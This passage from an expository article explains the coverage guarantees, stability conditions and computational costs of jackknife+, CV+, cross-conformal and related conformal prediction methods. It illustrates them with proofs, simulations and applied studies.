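The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so no guarantee better than 1 − 2α can hold for all sample sizes. But the result gives little information about small samples. At α = 0.1, the expression is below the 90% target only when n is above roughly 38,000, and it exceeds 100% when n is below about 8,100. Barber and colleagues call the constant 6 an artefact of the proof and say a more careful construction could certainly improve it.

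This construction also uses circles. Each case is "bad" with probability slightly below 2α, in which case its outcome is a large number τ. Otherwise it is "good" and its outcome is 0. Every case also has a random sign, +1 or −1, and a random number c between −1 and 1. The algorithm predicts 0 for a good case. For a bad case, it predicts τ times c times the product of all the signs in the training data, which is never above the true value τ.

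Leaving out a point with a negative sign reverses the sign of the product. About half of the leave-one-out models therefore make their largest errors on bad cases with low c, while the other half make them on bad cases with high c. Whatever its own c, a bad new case beats about half of the other bad points. It also beats all the good points, which have no error. Its share of wins is about

(1 − 2α) + α = 1 − α,

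which is just enough for the interval to miss it. The interval therefore misses nearly all bad cases, and these make up almost 2α of the total.

Nobody would choose such an algorithm for real predictions. Barber and colleagues expect coverage near 1 − α in practice, and they can prove it when the algorithm is stable. Without an assumption like stability, the standard guarantee is still 1 − 2α. In 2026, *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* used this guarantee to prove that a faster, approximate jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1 − 2α minus a term that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

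### The older jackknife can miss every time

The jackknife has no comparable guarantee. Suppose every outcome is 0, and consider an algorithm that predicts 0 when it has n − 1 training points and 1000 when it has n. It ignores the order of the points, so it is symmetric. The leave-one-out models all predict 0, so the residuals are all 0. The jackknife centers its interval on the full model's prediction, which gives [1000, 1000] and a coverage of 0%. The jackknife+ uses only the leave-one-out models, so its interval is [0, 0] and its coverage is 100%.

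Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar example in which the algorithm predicts 0 from an even number of points and 1 from an odd number. Barber and colleagues use an algorithm that predicts 0 for any case with the same features as a training point, and a number that grows with the size of the training set for all other cases. The true outcomes are again all 0, and no two cases share the same features. The naive and jackknife intervals then have zero coverage, even if the user widens them by a fixed margin chosen in advance. The jackknife+ interval still covers the true outcome because its lower limit is exactly 0.

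The tournament proof fails for the jackknife at step 1. When a jackknife interval misses, the full model's error on the new case is larger than most of the leave-one-out residuals. But the full model was fitted to all n training points, so none of the games use it, and its error can be huge even if the new case loses every game.

### Why jackknife-minmax guarantees 1 − α

Barber and colleagues prove that jackknife-minmax, which starts from the smallest and largest leave-one-out predictions, covers with probability at least 1 − α. Their proof makes games harder to win. Point i now beats point j only if the smallest residual that i has in any of its games is larger than j's residual in the game between them:

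minₗ Rᵢₗ > Rⱼᵢ, where l runs over all the points other than i.

A point is still strange if it wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) games. Let a be a strange point whose smallest residual is the lowest among the strange points. Every other strange point's residual against a is at least its own smallest residual, and so at least a's smallest residual. Point a therefore can't beat any strange point, so all its wins are against the n + 1 − s points that are not strange. Since a has at least (1 − α)(n + 1) wins, s is at most α(n + 1), the same limit as for points on a single scale. By exchangeability again, the probability that the new point is strange is at most α.

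We still need to check that a miss makes the new case strange under the stricter rule. If the outcome lies above the jackknife-minmax interval, it exceeds even the largest leave-one-out prediction by more than the k-th smallest residual. The smallest of the models' errors on the new case is then larger than at least k of the training residuals, so the new case wins at least k games. The same reasoning applies below the interval, with the smallest prediction in place of the largest.

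In the card example, eight of the models predict 0 for card A and one predicts 10. The 8th smallest residual is 0, so the jackknife-minmax interval [0, 10] runs from the lowest prediction to the highest and contains the outcome that the jackknife+ missed.

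## When does it reach the coverage it aims for?

The proof that the jackknife+ comes close to its target coverage of 1 − α assumes that the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training point rarely changes a prediction by much. Stability is hard to verify, so much of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Two kinds of stability

An algorithm has (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability if removing training point i changes the prediction for a new case by at most ε, except with probability at most ν:

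P( |μ̂(Xₙ₊₁) − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − ν.

For house prices, ε might be $500 and ν might be 0.001. Leaving out one past sale would then change the predicted price of a new house by more than $500 at most 1 time in 1,000. This probability is over random draws of both the training data and the new case, so the same algorithm can be stable for one distribution or sample size and unstable for another.

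In-sample stability concerns the prediction for the removed point itself:

P( |μ̂(Xᵢ) − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − ν.

The two formulas look alike, but in-sample stability is much harder to achieve. The model that copies the price of the most similar house lacks it. That model predicts a training house's price exactly, but without that house it predicts some other house's price, which may be far off. For a new house, removing one of 200 sales changes the prediction only if that sale is the most similar one, which has probability 1/200. A model can therefore overfit badly and still have good out-of-sample stability.

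Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, has both kinds of stability. Barber and colleagues cite a proof that regression methods which set many coefficients to exactly zero can't have in-sample stability.

### What stability adds to the guarantee

If an algorithm has (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability, the jackknife+ interval, widened by 2ε at each end, has coverage of at least

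1 − α − 4√ν.

Under the same stability condition, the older jackknife interval, widened by ε at each end, has coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν. Barber and colleagues warn against treating the smaller widening as an advantage of the jackknife, because it results from how they define stability.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for the jackknife. Take all n + 1 points, including the new case, and let rᵢ be the error on point i of a model fitted to the other n points. These n + 1 errors are exchangeable, so the new case's error exceeds the usual quantile of the others with probability at most α. The new case's error comes from the full model μ̂, which the jackknife also uses for its prediction. The other errors come from models trained on the new case, whose outcome is unknown, so the jackknife uses the leave-one-out residuals Rᵢ instead. The models for rᵢ and Rᵢ differ only in whether their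 training data include the new case, so stability keeps the two errors within ε of each other except with probability ν.

On average, then, at most a fraction ν of the residuals are off by more than ε. The fraction may be higher in some data sets, but the probability that it exceeds √ν is at most √ν, since otherwise its average would be above ν. When the fraction is no more than √ν, these residuals add at most √ν to the chance of a miss, so the total loss of coverage is at most 2√ν. The jackknife+ also replaces the full model's prediction for the new case with the leave-one-out predictions. By the same reasoning, this change adds another ε to the widening and another 2√ν to the loss.

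Users can often skip the widening. Suppose the probability density of the outcome, given the features, never exceeds c. Widening the jackknife+ interval adds 4ε to its length, and the added part contains the outcome with probability at most 4εc. The ordinary interval therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν − 4εc. If the prices of houses with the same features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $30,000, c is about 0.0000133 per dollar. With ε at $500, skipping the widening lowers coverage by at most 2.7 percentage points.

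Because of the square root, the theorem helps only when ν is very small. At α = 0.1, it improves on the assumption-free guarantee of 80% only if 4√ν is below 0.1, so ν must be below 1/1,600. For the contrived algorithm that multiplies the signs of its training points, ν is roughly α, or 0.1, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee any coverage. It is this large because removing a training point reverses the algorithm's prediction for a bad case about half the time, and almost 2α of cases are bad.

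Steinberger and Leeb had already shown that the jackknife reaches its target coverage under a similar stability condition. According to Barber and colleagues, those results hold only in the limit of large samples and require noise that doesn't depend on the features. The newer theorem holds for any sample size and any distribution under which the algorithm is stable.

In-sample stability matters for the naive interval because that interval uses errors on the training data. If an algorithm has both kinds of stability, each training error is usually within ε of that point's leave-one-out residual, so overfitting can't have shrunk the error by much. The naive interval, widened by 2ε at each end, then also has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. The table summarises the guarantees, where "about 1 − α" means up to the terms in ε and ν.

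| Method | No stability assumed | Out-of-sample stability | Both kinds of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | None | None | About 1 − α |
| Jackknife | None | About 1 − α | About 1 − α |
| Jackknife+ | 1 − 2α | About 1 − α | About 1 − α |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1 − α | 1 − α | 1 − α |

### An algorithm with known stability

The K-nearest-neighbour method predicts the average outcome of the K training points most similar to the new case. Removing point i leaves the prediction unchanged unless i is one of those K neighbours. By exchangeability, that has probability K/n, so the method has out-of-sample stability with ε = 0 and ν = K/n, whatever the distribution. No widening is needed, and the jackknife+ has coverage of at least

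1 − α − 4√(K/n).

This guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but it improves on 1 − 2α only when n is greater than 16K/α², which is 1,600K at α = 0.1. With five neighbours (K = 5), that means more than 8,000 training points.

| Training points (K = 5, α = 0.1) | Guarantee from stability | Guarantee without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.7% | 80% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 87.2% | 80% |
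| 1,000,000 | 89.1% | 80% |

The low figures are due more to the theorem's generality than to any weakness in the method. Suppose there is only one feature, such as floor area, and no two distances are equal. Removing a training point can then change the new case's prediction only if that point is one of the new case's K nearest neighbours. The new case can also be among the K nearest neighbours of at most 2K training points, K on each side. At most 3K of the comparisons in the proof can therefore fail, and counting them directly gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 3K/(n + 1). With K = 5 and 1,000 training points, this lower bound is 88.5% instead of 61.7%.

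### Can a user know that an algorithm is stable?

Mathematicians can work out the stability of simple methods such as nearest neighbours and ridge regression. Many modern algorithms are too complex for that, so users can only test their stability by running them on data. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, study how much such testing can establish. They require that, for every unstable algorithm and every data distribution, the test has at most a small chosen probability, such as 5%, of declaring the algorithm stable.

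In their simplest example, the analyst divides the available data into separate sets of n training points, each with one extra case. For each set, the analyst fits the algorithm with and without the last training point and uses both fits to predict the extra case. The analyst counts how many pairs of predictions differ by more than ε, and declares the algorithm stable if this number is low enough compared with what chance would produce at a failure rate of ν.

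To show that ν is below 1/1,600 with a 5% error rate, an analyst needs at least 4,792 independent comparisons, even if the difference never exceeds ε. With 200 sales in each training set, this means 958,400 sales. Anyone with that much data could use split conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage of 1 − α without assuming stability. Resampling the same few hundred sales can produce enough comparisons, but they aren't independent, so the calculation doesn't apply.

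Kim and Barber also prove limits on how well any black-box test can detect stability without assumptions about the algorithm or the data. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends this work to tests with limited computation. It finds that stability is hard to test even when the analyst can see the full formula of every fitted model, not just its predictions.

Another option is to make the algorithm stable. Bagging fits an algorithm to many random samples of the training data and averages the predictions. Random forests, which average many decision trees, are a well-known example. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove that bagging stabilises any algorithm whose predictions stay within a fixed range, even a highly unstable one. If each sample contains a fraction p of the n points, drawn without replacement, and predictions lie between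 0 and 1, the bagged algorithm is stable for every ε and ν such that

νε² is at least a constant times (1/n) · p/(1 − p),

provided it averages enough models. This is a stronger property than out-of-sample stability, because it holds for every data set and every new case when the removed point is chosen at random. It doesn't imply in-sample stability, so a bagged model can still overfit.

The result improves the jackknife+ guarantee only when there is a lot of data. With samples of half the data, p/(1 − p) is 1, so reaching ν = 1/1,600 with ε at a tenth of the range of predictions requires an n of about 160,000, ignoring the constant. Soloff and colleagues show that their bound is the best possible up to a constant, so a much better one would need some assumption about the underlying algorithm. In practice, bagging can help with far less data. In their simulation with 500 training points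 and 200 features, removing a point often changed the predictions of logistic regression much more than those of its bagged version. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the theorem to the removal of several points at once and uses stability to study coverage for a single training set.

### The original simulation

For most algorithms and sample sizes, theory alone can't show that the jackknife+ will reach 1 − α coverage. Barber and colleagues first tested it in their least-squares simulation, with 100 training points and a 90% target. They controlled how unstable the algorithm was by changing the number of features, d. The outcomes were a linear function of the features plus normal noise. For each d from 5 to 200, in steps of 5, they ran 50 trials with 100 test cases each.

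With d well below 100, the jackknife and the jackknife+ both had coverage of about 90% and intervals of nearly the same width. At d = 100, the jackknife's coverage dropped to about 50%, and it stayed well below the target when d was slightly larger. The jackknife+ still had coverage of about 90% in both cases, with intervals only slightly wider than the jackknife's. When d was much larger than 100, the two methods again performed almost the same.

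Least squares is unstable at d = 100 because it has as many coefficients as training points. Only one set of coefficients fits all 100 points exactly, noise included, and those coefficients can be huge. When one point is left out, many sets fit the other 99 exactly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The full model's set also fits those 99 points, so the leave-one-out coefficients are never larger overall, and the leave-one-out models' predictions tend to be less erratic. The jackknife takes its prediction from the full model but its margin of error from the leave-one-out models, so its intervals are too short for its errors. The jackknife+ takes both from the leave-one-out models.

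When there are many more features than data points, many sets of coefficients also fit the full training set exactly, and choosing the smallest coefficients makes the full model stable again. Barber and colleagues connect this to research on models that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.

The simulation also shows that stability is sufficient but not necessary for reaching the target coverage. The jackknife+ reached 90% at d = 100, where the algorithm was very unstable and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Ordinary instability doesn't seem to produce the cycles that push coverage down towards 1 − 2α.

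### Three real data sets

Barber and colleagues then compared the methods on three real prediction problems:

- violent crime per person in 1,994 US communities, from 99 features such as income and age distribution;
- the number of comments on 52,397 blog posts in the next 24 hours, from 280 features;
- the use of medical services by 33,005 people, from 107 features such as age, income and occupation.

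In each trial, they drew 200 cases at random for training and tested the intervals on the rest. They ran 20 trials for each of three algorithms (ridge regression, random forests with 20 trees, and neural networks). They did not tune the algorithms, since they wanted to compare the intervals rather than the predictions. They left out full conformal prediction because it required too much computation, but included 10-fold CV+, a variant of the jackknife+ that needs less computation because it leaves out a tenth of the data at a time instead of a single point.

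The jackknife and jackknife+ both had extremely close to 90% coverage. In some settings, where the algorithm was less stable, the jackknife+ had slightly higher coverage. The table shows these results alongside those of the simulation.

| Method | Coverage in the simulation | Coverage on real data | Width on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Far below 90%, and zero from d = 100 | Below 90% in some settings | Too narrow where coverage fell short |
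| Jackknife | About 90%, but about 50% at d = 100 | Very close to 90% | Usually the narrowest of the methods near 90% |
| Jackknife+ | About 90% throughout | Very close to 90% | Similar to the jackknife, sometimes slightly wider |
| 10-fold CV+ | About 90% or higher | Close to 90% | Usually wider than the jackknife+ |
| Split conformal | About 90% throughout | Close to 90% | Usually wider than CV+, but sometimes similar to the jackknife+ |
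| Jackknife-minmax | Above 90% | Generally above 90% | At least as wide as the jackknife+ |
| Full conformal | Above 90% when least squares overfits | Not tested | Not tested |

These results favour the jackknife+ over the jackknife mainly because it protects against serious failures. The two performed almost the same on the real data, and the jackknife failed seriously only in the simulation. The jackknife+ has a more practical advantage over split conformal prediction, because it gives shorter intervals. Barber and colleagues expect this advantage to be small when the data set is large and a simple model predicts well. All the tests drew training and test cases at random from the same data set, so exchangeability held by design.

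### Polynomial models of engineering simulations

Later studies have compared the jackknife+ with other methods in particular applications, and their results are less uniform. Hatstatt and colleagues, who report the most favourable results, fitted polynomials to two standard test functions. The Ishigami function has three inputs, and the Borehole function, which describes water flowing through a borehole, has eight. They used 200 training points for polynomials with all terms up to a given degree, and 40 for sparse polynomials, which keep only the most useful terms. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 1,000 test points and target coverages from 50% to 95%.

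The jackknife+ had average coverage close to or slightly above its target, and well above 1 − 2α. Intervals from a common bootstrap method usually missed the true value too often. That method refits the model to random resamples of the data and takes the range of the resulting predictions. It measures how much the predictions vary but leaves out the models' remaining error.

Their first attempt with sparse polynomials broke the symmetry condition in the way Liu and Xu warn against. They chose the polynomial terms once, using all 40 points, and kept those terms in every leave-one-out fit. Coverage dropped considerably and varied widely between repetitions, although it generally stayed above 1 − 2α on average. Choosing the terms again for each leave-one-out fit solved the problem.

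The jackknife+ was worse than full conformal prediction at showing which predictions were unreliable. The width of its intervals had essentially no correlation with the size of the model's error, while the widths from full conformal prediction had a modest positive correlation and varied at least ten times as much from point to point. Hatstatt and colleagues therefore prefer full conformal prediction in high-risk applications, even though it took 5.6 to 6.7 seconds to compute intervals for 1,000 sparse predictions, compared with 0.5 to 1.1 seconds for the jackknife+.

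The widths of jackknife+ intervals vary between cases only through the spread of the leave-one-out predictions. A very stable algorithm leaves almost no spread, so its intervals have nearly the same width for every case. The stability that brings coverage to its target therefore also makes the intervals less informative about individual cases.

### Two medical studies with low coverage

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs*, Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues (2025) predicted the percentage change in medication dose between visits for 631 hospital patients with Parkinson's disease. They tested the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, a version of the jackknife+ built on a bootstrap ensemble, but not the plain jackknife+. The target coverage was 80%, so 1 − 2α is 60%. They also tried a two-stage approach, because the dose didn't change in about 75% of cases. A classifier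 first picks out the patients likely to need a change, and only they get an interval. The others get a prediction of exactly zero.

| Method | Coverage | Average length | Two-stage coverage | Two-stage length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 64.8% | 0.316 | 68.4% | 0.282 |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | 65.8% | 0.413 | 69.5% | 0.355 |
| CV+ | 82.6% | 0.539 | 82.3% | 0.421 |

CV+ reached the target, but the jackknife+-after-bootstrap fell far short, with coverage barely better than the naive interval's. At some settings of the classifier, its coverage for forecasts two or four years ahead was below 60%. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues suggest that correlation between the leave-one-out estimates is probably the cause. The results show that two methods with essentially the same worst-case guarantee can perform very differently on the same patients, but not that the plain jackknife+ would have failed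 as well.

*PRESCCO* tested the plain jackknife+ on patients with the mutation that causes Huntington disease. The aim was to find patients whose test scores were unusual for their stage of the disease, measured by the time until a certain disease event. Most patients leave the study before the event, so researchers know only a minimum for this time.

In simulations with 1,000 patients per study, the jackknife+ had average coverage of 89.9% against a target of 90%, about the same as the other methods. The half-width of its intervals averaged 6.76, with a standard deviation across simulated studies of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for split conformal prediction and 0.04 for the paper's own method. The paper's method reduces this variation by modelling how long patients take to reach the event and how long they stay in the study. It requires the outcome model and at least one of those two models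 to be correct.

On the real data, however, the jackknife+ had coverage below 90% in all 12 sets of intervals, one for each combination of four test scores and three ways of centring the interval. The researchers computed the intervals from 75% of 2,809 patients and tested them on the other 702. Coverage was 83.9% to 88.3% on three cognitive tests. On the fourth score, which combines movement, cognition and daily function, it was only 74.8% to 76.1%, compared with about 89% for split conformal prediction and 88.9% to 90.9% for the paper's own method.

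The theorem is about average coverage over many studies, so coverage below 80% in one study doesn't contradict it. But bad luck doesn't obviously explain the result either, since coverage in the simulations had a standard deviation of only one percentage point between studies. With one way of centring, the jackknife+ and split conformal intervals had nearly the same average half-width on the combined score (2.303 and 2.307), but their coverage was 75.5% and 89.0%. So the jackknife+ intervals weren't too short overall, and must have been badly placed or too narrow for the patients who needed wide ones.

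The fitting procedure may be part of the reason. In the simulations, the jackknife+ had to refit the model for every patient, so it used an estimator that needed less computation but drew only on patients who had reached the event. Split conformal prediction fitted its model once and could use an estimator that drew on all patients. If the Huntington analysis did the same, each leave-one-out model relied on fewer than a quarter of the patients, because 77.2% had left before the event. As *PRESCCO* points out, researchers would normally compute their intervals from all the patients they have, so they would have no held-out scores with which to detect such a shortfall.

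## What can be done when one model per data point costs too much?

The jackknife+ fits one model for each training point. With least squares and 200 house sales, this takes a fraction of a second. With a neural network that takes an hour to train, 200 fits would take more than eight days, and 50,000 would take more than five years. Several methods need far fewer fits, and most of them keep a coverage guarantee close to 1 − 2α.

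### What each method costs

The amount of computation a method needs depends on how many models it fits and how many predictions it makes with them. Barber and colleagues compare the methods on both counts for n training points and N new cases. In the table, K is the number of groups into which CV+ and cross-conformal prediction divide the data, and g is the number of candidate values that full conformal prediction tries. The example has n = 200 past sales, N = 1,000 new houses, K = 10 groups and g = 100 candidate prices. Split conformal prediction holds out half of the sales.

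| Method | Fits | Predictions (roughly) | Fits in the example | Predictions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | n + N | 1 | 1,100 |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | n + N | 201 | 1,200 |
| Jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax | n | n × N | 200 | 200,200 |
| CV+ and cross-conformal | K | n + K × N | 10 | 10,200 |
| Full conformal | N × g | N × g × n | 100,000 | About 20 million |

Fitting the models usually takes longer than making the predictions, since training a neural network takes far longer than using it once. The K-nearest-neighbour method is an exception because it needs almost no computation in advance but must search the training data for every prediction. Most of the time needed to compute its jackknife+ intervals is therefore spent on the 200,200 predictions.

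### CV+: leaving out groups of points

CV+ leaves out groups instead of single points. The user divides the training points at random into K equal groups, called folds, and fits K models, each to all the folds but one. Write k(i) for the fold that contains point i and μ̂₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎ for the model fitted without that fold. The residual of point i is

Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ̂₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎(Xᵢ)|.

For a new case with features x, the interval runs from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value of μ̂₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎(x) − Rᵢ to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest value of μ̂₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎(x) + Rᵢ. There are still n lower and n upper values, but they use only K different predictions. When K equals n, CV+ is the same as the jackknife+.

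With few folds, the interval can depend heavily on how the data are divided. Suppose again that the responses are 1, 2, …, 9, the model predicts the mean, and α = 0.2. Leaving out the folds {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8} and {3, 6, 9} in turn gives predictions of 5.5, 5 and 4.5, and the CV+ interval is [1, 9], the same as the jackknife+ interval. With the folds {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, the predictions are 6.5, 5 and 3.5, and the CV+ interval is [−1, 11].

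CV+ also trains each model on less data than the jackknife+ does. With 200 sales and ten folds, each CV+ model learns from 180 sales, compared with 199 for the jackknife+ and 100 for split conformal prediction with half the data held out. Training on less data usually makes the residuals larger and the intervals slightly wider.

Barber and colleagues prove that CV+ has coverage of at least

1 − 2α − min{ 2(K − 1)/(n + K), (m − 1)/(n + m) },

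where m = n/K is the number of points in a fold. The two terms in the minimum come from different proofs. The first is small when there are few folds, and the second is small when there are many. The table gives both for n = 200 and α = 0.1, in percentage points.

| Folds | Points per fold | Extra loss, first proof | Extra loss, second proof | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 33.0 | 79.0% |
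| 5 | 40 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 76.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 71.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 75.7% |
| 50 | 4 | 39.2 | 1.5 | 78.5% |
| 200 | 1 | 99.5 | 0 | 80.0% |

Ten folds, a common choice, has the weakest guarantee at this sample size. For any number of folds K, the extra loss in guaranteed coverage is never more than √(2/n), where n is the number of training points. If K is fixed, the loss shrinks quickly as n grows. With ten folds and 10,000 training points, it is less than 0.2 percentage points.

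### Two proofs for CV+

**The proof for few folds** treats each fold as the held-out set in a run of split conformal prediction. For fold k, it compares the new case's error with the m residuals in that fold:

pₖ = (1 + the number of residuals in fold k at least as large as the new case's error)/(m + 1).

By the usual rank argument, pₖ is a valid p-value. The average of the K p-values is at or below any threshold t with probability at most 2t, even though they depend on one another. To see why, let φ(p) = max(0, 2 − p/t). Since φ is convex and decreasing, and φ(t) = 1, the average of the φ(pₖ) is at least 1 whenever the average p-value is at most t. But each φ(pₖ) has an expected value of at most 2t, the area under φ. Their average does too, so it is 1 or more with probability at most 2t.

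If CV+ misses the new outcome, the new case's error is larger than at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the residuals. Adding up the p-values shows that their average is then at most

α + (1 − α)(K − 1)/(n + K).

Doubling this bounds the chance of a miss, and dropping the factor 1 − α gives the formula in the guarantee. The extra loss arises because every pₖ has a 1 added to its count, so 1 is added K times instead of once. This is also why the argument fails for the jackknife+, which has one point per fold. Every pₖ is then 1/2 or 1, so the average can't fall below 1/2.

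**The proof for many folds** adapts the jackknife+ tournament. It imagines m new cases instead of one, so that they form an extra fold. Points play only against points in other folds, using a model fitted without either player's fold. As before, a point is strange if it wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) games. Two strange points in the same fold never play each other, so neither has to lose, and this leaves room for more strange points. The number of strange points is now at most

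2α(n + 1) + m − 2,

out of n + m points. With 200 sales, ten folds and α = 0.1, whole-number counting gives at most 58 strange points out of 220. Coverage is therefore at least 73.6%, slightly better than the 71.4% from the simplified formula.

Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the two proofs also need different assumptions. The p-value proof needs only exchangeable data, so the fitting algorithm may depend on the order of the training points. The tournament proof needs a symmetric algorithm and data that can be extended with further exchangeable cases. Independent draws can be extended this way, but a pack of ten cards can't if nine are training data and the tenth is the test case, because no cards are left for the extra fold.

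CV+ intervals usually contain the true value at least as often as the target rate of 1 − α. One reason is that p-values that differ from each other rarely have a very low average. For example, the average of two independent p-values is 0.1 or less only 2% of the time. If K stays fixed as the dataset grows, the K models often end up making nearly the same predictions. Their residuals are then directly comparable, as in split conformal prediction, and coverage approaches 1 − α.

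### Cross-conformal prediction

CV+ is closely related to an older method from Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*. Cross-conformal prediction uses the same K models and the same residuals, but tests each candidate outcome y separately. It pools the comparisons from all the folds into

p(y) = (1 + the number of points i with Rᵢ ≥ |y − μ̂₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎(x)|)/(n + 1)

and keeps y if p(y) is greater than α. When there are few folds, p(y) is close to the average of the fold p-values.

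Vovk had no proof of coverage at the time and tested the method by classifying 4,601 emails as spam or not spam. Over eight random splits into 3,600 training and 1,001 test emails, the error rates were close to their targets with both five and ten folds. The results were also more stable than those of split conformal prediction. For each email, Vovk computed a "confidence" equal to 1 minus the smaller of the two labels' p-values, which is not a calibrated probability that the predicted label is right. The average confidence varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for split conformal prediction. Vovk also tried Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, but its error rates were far from their targets because the fold p-values are heavily dependent.

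Equivalently, each training point contributes an interval from μ̂₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎(x) − Rᵢ to μ̂₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎(x) + Rᵢ, and the cross-conformal set contains every value that lies in at least ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ of these n intervals. With 200 sales and α = 0.1, a price is in the set if it lies in at least 20 of the 200 intervals.

The cross-conformal set always lies inside the CV+ interval. A price above the CV+ interval exceeds at least 181 of the 200 upper ends, so it lies in at most 19 of the intervals, too few to be in the set. The same holds for a price below the CV+ interval. A price inside the CV+ interval can also be left out of the set, because some intervals may lie entirely below it and others entirely above it. CV+ counts these two groups separately, while cross-conformal prediction adds them together.

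Suppose there are two folds, one model predicts $300,000 for a house, the other predicts $500,000, and no residual exceeds $50,000. None of the 200 intervals contains $400,000, so the cross-conformal set has a gap between one piece around $300,000 and another around $500,000. The CV+ interval also includes the prices in between.

The smaller set has the same proven guarantee, because both CV+ proofs work by showing that the cross-conformal set rarely misses. Finding the set also takes little extra computation. Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2021), in *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods*, sort the 2n ends of the intervals and move through them in order, adding 1 to a count at each lower end and subtracting 1 after each upper end. The set is every stretch where the count is high enough. They conclude that users should always prefer cross-conformal prediction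 to the jackknife+. Users who need a single interval can take the shortest one that contains the set.

But the gain can be small. Even in a setting that Gupta and colleagues picked because it made the difference most pronounced, the average width was 15.36 for the jackknife+ version, 14.67 for the cross-conformal set and 14.73 for the shortest interval containing that set. All three had about 91% coverage. For the nine numbers, the jackknife+ and cross-conformal prediction give the same interval.

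Changing the cutoff slightly removes the extra loss from the guarantee. The modified method keeps y if the true average of the fold p-values exceeds α, which guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α for any number of folds. With 200 sales and ten folds, it rejects a price only if the price's error exceeds at least 189 of the 200 residuals, instead of 181. With one point per fold, it does not reject any price.

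*Cross-conformal e-prediction* also removes the factor of 2, by using e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis. One example is the new case's error divided by the average error across the fold's m points and the new case. If a candidate outcome y is the true one, exchangeability makes the expected value of this ratio 1. An average of e-values is still an e-value, and it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Rejecting y when the average is at least 1/α therefore guarantees coverage of 1 − α.

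This e-value gives wider sets. At α = 0.1, it rejects a candidate only when the candidate's error is at least about ten times the average. For normally distributed errors and large folds, that threshold is about 8 standard deviations, while an ordinary 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations each way. Using squared errors in the ratio reduces the threshold to about 3.2 standard deviations.

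### Reusing the models of an ensemble

Many predictions already come from a bagged ensemble, such as a random forest. Applying the jackknife+ in the ordinary way means building a new ensemble for each point left out. With 200 sales and 100 models per ensemble, that takes 20,000 fits. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap instead reuses the original 100 models:

1. Draw B random samples from the training points and fit a model to each.
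2. For each training point i, average the predictions of the models whose samples did not include i. Use this average as the leave-one-out model μ̂₋ᵢ.
3. Compute the residuals and the interval with the jackknife+ formula.

If each sample consists of 200 draws with replacement from 200 sales, any given sale has about a 37% chance of being left out. With 100 models, the leave-one-out average for each sale therefore uses about 37 of them. Users who already planned to build the ensemble don't need to fit any extra models, which is why the title of *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* calls the method free.

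The method has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, but only if B is random. All B samples leave out the new case, because it isn't in the training data, but only some leave out any given training point. If B is fixed, this difference breaks the symmetry that the tournament proof relies on.

Choosing the number of samples, B, at random can restore the symmetry. Suppose B̃ samples were drawn from all n + 1 points and those containing the new case were discarded. B is the number left. If each sample has n draws with replacement, B has a binomial distribution with B̃ trials and success probability (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ, so a user can draw it without seeing the new case. For 200 sales and B̃ = 271, B averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 8.

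For a fixed B, the guaranteed coverage is close to 1 − 2α if the leave-one-out averages depend little on which samples were drawn. Averaging enough models with bounded predictions ensures this, but meeting the bound can take thousands of models. According to the paper, the choice between a random and a fixed B probably doesn't matter much in most settings with large ensembles.

The experiments used the same three data sets and types of model as the original jackknife+ study, but with only 40 training points. Coverage was near the 90% target in ten random splits of each data set. The method's intervals were neither consistently wider nor narrower than those from building a separate ensemble for each left-out point. With samples of 40 draws, it needed about 55 fits on average, compared with 800 for the separate ensembles.

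Averaging also gave narrower intervals than the jackknife+ on a single base model for random forests and, in some settings, for neural networks. Ridge regression had less room to improve because it is already stable. The tests were small because of the computation required by the method that needed 800 fits. They don't explain the method's low coverage in the study of Parkinson's medication.

### Quantile out-of-bag intervals

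QOOB, a method from Gupta and colleagues, reuses an ensemble and also predicts how uncertain each case is. It uses a random forest to predict a low and a high quantile of the outcome instead of its mean. For a 90% target, the defaults are the 20th and 80th percentiles. For each training point, the trees that did not use it predict this range. The point's error is how far its outcome lies outside the range, and is negative if the outcome lies inside. QOOB then forms a cross-conformal set from these errors. If the forest predicts a wide range of prices for mansions, mansions get wide intervals even when all the trees agree.

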